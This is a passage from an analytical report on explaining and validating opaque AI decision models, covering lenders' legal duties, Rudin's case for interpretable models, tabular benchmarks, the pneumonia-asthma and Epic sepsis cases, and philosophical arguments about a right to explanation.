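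If the vendor supplies only a score, and the lender can't run test queries or obtain reasons, the lender can't write either letter. It therefore can't lawfully use the model to refuse credit in either jurisdiction, however accurate the model is.

### When the buyer has the duty and the vendor has the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision can depend on a model, data sources, software services, business rules and staff, and several companies may control them. The company using the system often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but its logs may leave out the model version, the configuration, the thresholds and any later processing of the output. For an LLM, the logs may also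 omit the prompt and the documents it retrieved.

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March, the vendor updates the model in June, and she complains in September. The lender still has her application and her risk score of 40%. When it runs the application through the updated model, the score is 28%, low enough for approval. The March version may have been wrong about her, or the vendor may have changed how the model counts missed payments. The lender cannot tell which without the old version, and an explanation from the new version would describe a different decision.

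The Austrian case was simpler because D&B calculated the score, so it had both the evidence behind the score and the duty to explain it. A vendor that holds credit records and sends the lender a finished score may be in the same position under the GDPR. But if the lender runs a licensed model on its own applicants' data, the lender will normally have the GDPR duty. The American duty and Article 86 apply to the lender in both cases.

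Article 13 will eventually require vendors to supply some of the missing information, but mainly about how the system works in general. The lender won't be able to use that to reconstruct the decision on one applicant in March. For that, it needs the vendor to keep old versions of the system and their settings for as long as applicants can complain, and to rerun a disputed application on request.

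Trade secrets create a further problem for a lender with only query access. The Court of Justice lets a company protect its secrets by showing them to an authority or court instead of the applicant, but the lender cannot show a formula it has never seen. The contract should oblige the vendor to send the material directly to the authority or court. This also suits the vendor, because the lender never sees its formula.

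### Whether technical explanations serve the law's aims

Several researchers argued in 2026 that an explanation can comply with the law and still be of little use to the person who receives it. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. SmarterArticles also says that Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, considers technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

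The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues make this criticism more precise. The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but the kind it suggested is very close to a counterfactual, which cannot prove a particular decision wrong. A loan applicant could receive that explanation and still have no proof that the lender should have approved her.

The argument for giving explanations is that they can help people contest a decision even if they don't prove an error themselves. An applicant who learns that two missed payments counted against her can produce a bank statement showing that she missed only one. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this kind of factual error as a ground for reversing a decision, and the applicant is more likely to find it if she knows which data mattered. BEUC says consumers need meaningful explanations and wants the law to provide them, which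 would make little sense if explanations were inevitably fictitious.

The critics' argument is stronger when the applicant's file is correct but the model has misjudged her. She then needs someone to reconsider her case, perhaps with evidence the model never used, such as a new job offer. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive both provide for human intervention as well as an explanation. Human review will help her only if the reviewer has the authority and information to overrule the score, because an officer who sees only the same 40% has little reason to decide differently.

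## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

With the three-feature scorecard, the lender could write either letter using only a calculator, so it would have little reason to buy 800 boosted trees unless they predicted defaults better. Many vendors and buyers assume that they do, because they expect a model that is simple enough to read to be less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known criticism of that assumption.

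### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who develops interpretable models, argues from three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation is always unfaithful to some degree. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Black boxes hide errors in the training data, the model and the inputs.
3. For most high-stakes problems, somebody can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.

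She concludes that organisations should not use black boxes for those decisions.

The experiments on SHAP and LIME described earlier largely support Rudin's doubts about explanations, although the best tools did far better than chance. Her examples of hidden errors vary in strength. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>) will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a rule that needs three facts. In another example, a neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in the images and described the equipment, not the patient. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but she says the same of a black box with post-hoc explanations, so the example gives no reason to prefer either.

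Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. She warns that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help.

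The ban is narrower than the article's title. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses may need a complete black box, although she had not yet come across one. Her rule would remove most black boxes from lending and sentencing if interpretable models usually match their accuracy. But if interpretable models usually fall slightly short, a vendor could avoid the rule by pointing to a gap of a tenth of a percentage point.

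### The Rashomon set

A simple model may be as accurate as a complex one because many models often fit a dataset almost equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's discovery suggests otherwise, since a large collection of good models is likely to include some simple ones.

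Let *F* be all the models under consideration, *L*(*f*) the loss of model *f* (for example, the share of borrowers it gets wrong), and *f*\* the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best model's loss. The user chooses ε, either as a fixed amount or as a percentage of the best loss (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning*).

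Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, each described by three yes-or-no features (the numbers are invented). The features divide the borrowers into eight groups. A model must approve or refuse each group, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible models.

| Missed payment | High credit use | New job | Defaulted | Repaid | Best decision | Extra errors if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
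| Yes | Yes | Yes | 120 | 40 | Refuse | 80 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90 | 50 | Refuse | 40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 58 | 62 | Approve | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 63 | 57 | Refuse | 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 61 | 59 | Refuse | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 50 | 80 | Approve | 30 |
| No | No | Yes | 35 | 75 | Approve | 40 |
| No | No | No | 20 | 80 | Approve | 60 |

The best model makes 369 errors, but it is strange because, among people with a missed payment and low credit use, it approves those who are new in their jobs and refuses the rest. The rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment" makes 375 errors. If ε is one percentage point, or ten errors, the Rashomon set contains seven of the 256 models, including that rule and "refuse anyone with at least two of the three risk factors". The best model probably makes six fewer errors than the missed-payment rule by luck, because the two differ only on 240 people, about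 half of whom defaulted.

The set has seven members because outcomes in three of the groups are split almost evenly. If each of those groups had split 100 to 20, reversing any decision would add at least 30 errors, and the set would contain only the best model, even if that model were strange. This is why Rudin distinguishes noisy problems, where people with the same features can have different outcomes, from problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Predicting loan defaults is a very noisy problem, because one borrower may later lose their job while another with an identical file does not.

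Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that, for larger classes of models, the Rashomon set contains simpler models under certain assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains one version of this result. Suppose every complex model is within distance δ of a simple one. If the Rashomon set has room for four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, it contains at least four simple models, one in each ball.

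The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. The lender wants to know whether scorecards can come close to boosted trees on its data, and the theorem doesn't settle that. Rudin, Chen and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that if you train several very different kinds of model and they all perform about equally well, an accurate simple model is more likely to exist, though the lender still has to find it.

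### Reoffending and credit scores

The most famous comparison is with COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the training error by at least half a percentage point. Rudin prints one of the resulting lists, trained on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

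In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from round to round, so this half-point difference is not meaningful. The rule lists were also no fairer than COMPAS, since both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

The result is strong evidence that COMPAS's secret method gave courts in that county no extra accuracy, but weak evidence about whether complex models are more accurate than simple ones. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The rule lists also had the advantage of being trained on local records, though a buyer with good records of its own could also train a model on them.

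Credit scoring is a more relevant test. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, the organisers thought no model could be both accurate and interpretable on this data. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes, but she gives no figures and had an interest in the outcome.

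Older evidence comes from inside the industry. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), described his experience in a reply to Breiman's 2001 article. According to Rudin, Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 features all performed equally well on test data. His large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

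A readable model can also become more accurate because people can correct it. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, the team found mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did. A lender that licenses a finished model gets this benefit only if the vendor acts on what the lender finds.

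### Additive models, boosted trees and neural networks

Broader comparisons use GAMs, which add up one curve per feature. A popular modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*. The EBM learns its curves by boosting, as boosted trees do, but one feature at a time. Nori and colleagues found its accuracy comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from standard test datasets, including one for predicting income from census records.

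The largest comparison with neural networks is *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a review of 143 papers and 430 datasets by Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025). The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the GAM on 19%, called them equal on 9%, and reached no clear verdict on the rest. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the reported results, they found that neither model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though this advantage shrank over time.

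These findings may not hold for a lender with half a million borrowers and 60 features. Half of the datasets with a known size had no more than 1,400 rows, and the typical dataset had seven features. Most of the networks were also tiny by current standards, usually with a single layer between input and output. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds GAMs competitive on tabular data (data in rows and columns), particularly when there is little of it.

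The strongest evidence against Rudin on tabular data comes from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives such a model the records of its past borrowers and of a new applicant, and the model predicts whether the applicant will repay, without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares 41 methods on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025, *TabArena*). The table shows results for the 98 datasets where the task was to sort cases into categories, such as default or repayment.

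| Method | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 93% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,169 | 78% |
| Random forest | 962 | 52% |
| Linear models | 949 | – |

The linear models perform much worse than the foundation model, but they nearly match random forests, which are far harder to interpret. Elo ratings count wins but not their size, so a method could lead the table by winning every comparison by a small margin. The gaps are not all small, though. Averaged across datasets, the best method's error was 31% lower than that of the linear models and 21% lower than CatBoost's.

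*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports similar results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, where one version of the TabPFN-3.5 foundation model ranked first. Based on the ratings in Cheng and colleagues, the standard version would beat tuned CatBoost on about 93% of those datasets. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems is much harder to defend at the end of 2026.

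The benchmarks don't rule out Rudin's view of credit. They average over many kinds of task, including some with columns of text, where a linear model is at a serious disadvantage. None of the 41 methods on BeyondArena is a GAM, and Rudin considers purely linear models too simple for most problems. A buyer interested in GAMs can consult TabArena's public leaderboard, which Erickson and colleagues launched with 16 models, including an EBM. For an ordinary credit file, a well-built GAM will probably be nearly as accurate as boosted trees, but a scorecard may not match the newest foundation models.

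### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's theory also helps explain where simple models fail. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a sufficiently complex model can get nearly every answer right. A single pixel, however, means nothing by itself. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, call deep learning (neural networks with many layers) the leading technique for computer vision. Rudin names speech as another field where the choice of method affects performance. Scorecards cannot read a scan, transcribe a phone call or summarise an applicant's letter.

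Rudin's answer is to build some interpretability into the neural network. In one design, the network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see which comparisons counted, but not how the network calculates the similarity between two patches. Such a model deserves a higher interpretability grade than an ordinary network but a much lower one than a scorecard.

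A lender can sometimes use a black-box model only for the part of the job that needs one. For example, an LLM could extract an applicant's monthly income from her bank statements. Staff could check the figure against the statements, and the lender could then use it in a scorecard to make the decision. The lender would need to test how much accuracy it lost by discarding the rest of the text in the statements.

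### What a small gap costs the lender

Benchmarks for yes-or-no predictions often report AUC. For the lender, this is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Vendors may present a gain of 0.02 as a major improvement, so converting the gain into a number of people is useful for judging its size.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender refuses the riskiest 2,000. The table assumes that each model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for defaulters and one for everyone else.

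| | Simple model (AUC 0.78) | Complex model (AUC 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 458 | 425 |
| Good applicants refused | 1,458 | 1,425 |
| Correct decisions | 80.8% | 81.5% |

The simple model leads to 33 more defaults and 33 more wrongful refusals. The two numbers are equal because the lender refuses 2,000 people either way, so each extra defaulter it approves takes the place of someone who would have repaid. If a default costs £4,000 and a repaid loan earns £400, the simple model costs the lender about £145,000 more per 10,000 applicants. The complex model may therefore be cheaper for the lender, even after it pays for an explanation tool and the extra validation.

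Each model wrongly refuses more than 1,400 people, so what happens after a refusal also matters. If clearer reasons helped an extra 3% of the 1,458 good applicants refused by the simple model to find and correct an error in their files, 44 more people would get loans. That is more than the 33 extra good applicants the simple model refuses. The 3% is hypothetical, but a lender could estimate the real figure from its own complaints.

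Larger accuracy gaps are harder to offset. If the complex model were five percentage points more accurate at the same refusal rate, the simple one would lead to 250 more defaults and 250 more wrongful refusals per 10,000 applicants.

### Who pays for the search

A lender that can only choose among products on sale can use an accurate simple model only if a vendor has built it, and vendors have little reason to look for one. Rudin observes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if an interpretable model replaced its product. A very short formula is also easy to copy, which gives a vendor a reason to make its model more complicated than necessary.

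Finding the best short rule list or scorecard can also be expensive, because it is a hard computing problem and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. This is probably true for society as a whole, but the vendor would pay the analysts, while much of the harm from a flawed model falls on applicants and defendants. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public.

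Her proposed ban would put the burden on vendors, who could sell a black box only if no equally accurate transparent model existed. But a vendor that finds no such model may not have looked hard, so a workable ban would have to specify which methods the vendor must try and how much effort it must make. The weaker reporting rule doesn't require proof that no such model exists, and a buyer can adopt it by contract without waiting for a law.

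A medium-sized lender can also do some of the work itself. The software for fitting an EBM is free, and an analyst who knows the lender's data could probably produce a reasonable first model within weeks. A small lender with only a hundred recorded defaults has too little data, so it would have to pool records with other lenders, where the law allows, or rely on the vendor.

### A simple benchmark on the buyer's own data

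The lender should not pay for a complex model until it has seen the model beat a simple one on its own borrowers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly require developers to justify a complex model by showing that it improves on rival models in a variety of scenarios. They would excuse a model from the full explainability standards only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, its explainability gap was limited, and the firm had sufficient safeguards.

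A weak benchmark would make any black box look good. Rudin complains that researchers have an incentive to tune their own methods more than the ones they compare them with, and a vendor has the same incentive. The lender should therefore name the comparison methods in the tender. A GAM and a short scorecard are sensible choices, and both should receive as much tuning as the vendor's model.

The vendor's model may also be more accurate because it was trained on far more data, and the lender could wrongly credit the model's complexity. Suppose the vendor's boosted trees, trained on five million borrowers, reach an AUC of 0.80 on the lender's customers, while a GAM that the lender trained on its own 20,000 borrowers reaches 0.77. The lender then asks the vendor to train a GAM on the same five million borrowers, and it reaches 0.795. Most of the gap came from the data, so the lender should ask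 to buy the vendor's GAM.

The tender could set out the test as follows:

1. The lender sets aside its most recent borrowers with known outcomes, and the vendor does not see them before the test.
2. The lender trains a GAM and a scorecard on its earlier borrowers. The vendor trains the same two types on its own data, using the same features as its main model.
3. The lender runs all the models on the borrowers it set aside. It reports the AUC, and the number of defaults and wrongful refusals at its own refusal rate.
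4. It repeats the comparison for important groups, such as self-employed people, and for any period of high unemployment in its records.
5. Before seeing the results, it decides how large an improvement would justify a model that it cannot read.

The lender needs to compare the models on enough borrowers to distinguish a real difference from chance. In the example with 33 extra defaults, the complex model makes 66 more correct decisions per 10,000 borrowers. Suppose the two models disagree about 1,000 of those borrowers, with the complex model right about 533 and the simple one about 467. McNemar's test, used earlier for the CVs, gives 66<sup>2</sup> / 1,000 = 4.4, just above the threshold of 3.84. With only 2,000 borrowers and the same rates, the test would give about 0.9, and the difference could easily be chance.

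The records cover only people who received loans, so the test provides little evidence about applicants the lender has always refused. A vendor whose other customers have lent to such people may have evidence about them, and the lender should ask to see it alongside the benchmark's results. The lender should also repeat the whole comparison when the vendor replaces the model, because a simple model that was less accurate than one version may match the next.

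## Whether proven reliability can take the place of an explanation

Suppose the vendor's black box outperforms the alternatives on the lender's benchmark by a wide margin every time the lender runs the test. Some philosophers think this record is enough to justify using the model. Others think the lender should still give a refused applicant its reasons. Much of this debate is about medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody knows.

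### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 against requiring medical AI to be explainable. His argument has four steps:

1. Medicine rightly uses treatments whose mechanism is unknown, provided that tests show they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood.
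2. Plausible explanations in medicine are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false.
3. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can read it, some patients' diseases go undiagnosed and others have needless tests.
4. Accuracy that has been validated in use should therefore come before explanation.

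London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. He limits the argument to fields where people understand causes poorly. A structural engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, because engineering theory is good enough to predict it. Credit is closer to medicine, since nobody has a theory that can predict which borrowers will default. The third step applies only where the readable model is less accurate, which is often not the case.

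The comparison with drugs has a weakness. A doctor can't explain how lithium works, but she can tell a patient that she is prescribing it for his bipolar disorder. If an opaque model recommends lithium for one patient and not for another, the doctor may not know why. London replies that doctors also adjust treatment for age, other illnesses and much else, using judgement that they often cannot explain and that no trial has tested.

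Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* using reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight this way without knowing optics. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can likewise trust a medical AI's results if they have good evidence that it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

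In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but distinguish justifying a belief from justifying an action. The lender may have good grounds to believe that an applicant has a 40% risk of default, but whether it may refuse her without giving a reason is a separate question. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say their critics commonly worry that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

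### The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

London's argument depends on what counts as proof that a model works. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which good test results would have been misleading. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

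A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

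Testing the model on more patients from the same records could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it (the numbers are invented). The model predicts 5%, which matches the test records, so it looks accurate. If the hospital then sent 500 such patients home, 100 would die instead of 25.

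The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, but they feared the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM with a few added pairs of features on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and two more that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The GAM was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tested, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846 for a random forest, so in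 this comparison the hospital would not have lost accuracy by choosing the readable model.

London argues instead that the model in this case was right about who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose. Caruana (2022) similarly describes the original model, in a set of slides, as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. London also warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes. They could easily miss a harmful rule that looked sensible.

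London proposes testing the model on the exact decision it will inform, ideally in a trial that measures what happens to patients. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem, but only after some patients had died from it, and it might still have missed the problem. Suppose 10,000 patients take part, 500 of them with asthma, and using the model prevents 95 deaths among the other 9,500 but causes 75 among those with asthma. Total deaths fall by 20, so the trial looks like a success.

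The harm would show only if the researchers thought to report results for asthmatic patients separately. A readable model helps by showing which groups to check. For a black box, partial dependence plots could identify some of these groups, and a plot for asthma would probably have revealed this pattern.

### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital that buys a model for its reliability often has only the vendor's evidence of it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US seller of patient-record software, released a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

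*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of only 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard alert settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Among 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, a model with those rates would flag about 190. Only 23 of those flagged would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 47 cases.

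Epic had not miscalculated, but it had used a definition of sepsis that one of the 2021 researchers called "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful". He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Although a pill is the same in every hospital, a model's accuracy depends on each hospital's patients and records.

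Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table shows the AUCs.

| | Epic's own tests | Outside test, 2021 | Four health systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 |
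| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | – | 0.82–0.92 |

Version 1 was a form of logistic regression, and version 2 uses boosted trees that each hospital tunes on its own records. The more complex model was therefore better, and nobody needed an explanation to find that out, which supports London's argument. But hospitals had been using version 1 for about three years when the 2021 study appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

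Wong and colleagues suggest that version 1 may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help. A validator could have spotted this in a list of the model's features and warned buyers earlier. Secrecy was the obstacle for hospitals that could not see the list, since the model was simple enough in form to read.

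Version 2 still needs careful local testing. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of the total in advance.

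Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, hiding its scores from staff while they decided whether to use it. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. With the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, and sepsis was probably easy to rule out in them. The AUC was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, often a sign that they already suspect sepsis.

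Both 2026 studies measured how well the model predicted sepsis. Neither measured whether it saved lives.

In a statement quoted by the health journalist Anuja Vaidya, an Epic spokesperson said that the company already advises customers that models benefit from local validation. The spokesperson also said that most of the studies in the 2026 meta-analysis covered Epic's first-generation models.

### Whether critics hold machines to an unfair standard

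Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms hold them to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer who refuses an applicant might cite her missed payments. Nobody asks what happened in the officer's brain, and the officer may be wrong about what swayed him. Zerilli and colleagues think ordinary explanations like this, in terms of beliefs and aims, should be enough for machines too.

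This is only a limited defence of black boxes, because it lowers the standard for an explanation but still requires one. A model that returns only a score of 47 would still fail.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, wanting AI to be more transparent is a mistake. Hill attacks the second premise, which looks doubtful because people and machines might both be too opaque, and the machines might be easier to improve.

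Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022 with two arguments. The first is that people sometimes need to know how a system is designed. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after its automatic stability system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing explains very little. Investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change a design like that, but not a human brain, so they have more responsibility for the design.

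Their second argument is that ordinary reasons cannot explain some models' outputs. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Software can describe the combination in familiar terms, but nobody can check whether the description is faithful.

The first argument is more convincing, but it mostly supports giving validators and investigators access to the design. It does not show that a refused applicant needs the same information. The second argument applies better to images than to credit, where most features have plain meanings.

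Giving reasons can change how people behave afterwards. A loan officer who tells one applicant that two missed payments are too many is under some pressure to apply the same rule to the next. An explanation tool has no such effect on the model it describes. A model's mistakes can also spread much further than one officer's prejudice, because a fault in a vendor's model can affect applicants at every lender that licenses it.

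### Reasons for people who cannot walk away

This report has so far treated explanations mainly as a way to find errors. If that were their only purpose, good enough evidence of reliability could replace them. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to powerful institutions also need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means putting their interests to decision-makers, adjusting their behaviour to the rules, and challenging mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and, in many societies, lenders.

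Vredenburgh's example is an Australian government algorithm for finding overpaid benefits, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 in six months and claims benefits for the other six. The algorithm treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work, and sends her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong and correct it. Knowing how often the algorithm was right would not have helped them do this.

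She proposes a fairly modest right. Decision-makers would have to state the main rules and the reasons for them, and affected people would get free expert help. An institution could often keep a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules. But where a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply. She counts credit as an entitlement under US law.

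Vredenburgh is probably too optimistic about the simpler rules. She describes explanations of algorithms as possible and easy to produce, but the experiments on LIME and SHAP showed that such explanations can be wrong, and an applicant given a false rule would try to fix the wrong thing.

Other philosophers reject the right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge those systems by their outcomes instead. According to a summary by MINT Research, a philosophy research group, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a 2025 paper that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Judging by outcomes could show that a lender refuses too many good applicants from one group, but a particular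 applicant would not learn from this what to do next.

### Half the errors, in a hospital and in a court

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that look for cancer in scans. The readable one makes 400 errors in 10,000 scans and the opaque one makes 200. If careful trials at the hospital have confirmed this difference, most patients would want the opaque model, and the hospital would have good reason to use it.

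Now imagine a court choosing between two models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The readable one is wrong about 340 of every 1,000 defendants, much like the rule lists for Broward County, and the opaque one is wrong about 170. Many people who would accept the opaque model in the hospital would object to it here, even though it halves the errors in both places. Four premises could explain the difference:

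- The error count measures what matters. The hospital wants to know whether a patient has cancer, and a biopsy can settle that. A just sentence also depends on the seriousness of the crime and how far the defendant was to blame, which a prediction of reoffending does not measure.
- Errors come to light. A missed cancer usually shows itself eventually. If a court imprisons someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out.
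- The person can refuse. A patient can ask for a second opinion and wants the same thing as the hospital, an accurate diagnosis. A defendant cannot decline to be sentenced.
- The person needs reasons in order to act. Nobody can argue with a tumour, but a defendant may need to contest the prediction. Vredenburgh adds that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by following the rules.

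Changing one detail at a time shows which premises matter most. Even if the court knew about every error, the opaque model would still seem objectionable, so the second premise cannot be the main one. If a welfare agency used the scan model to stop a woman's disability payments, the task and the error rate would be the same as in the hospital, but she would now need reasons she could challenge. If the court used its opaque model only to offer places on a voluntary job-training course, most of the objection would disappear. The last two premises therefore explain most of the difference, and the first adds to it when the decision is a punishment.

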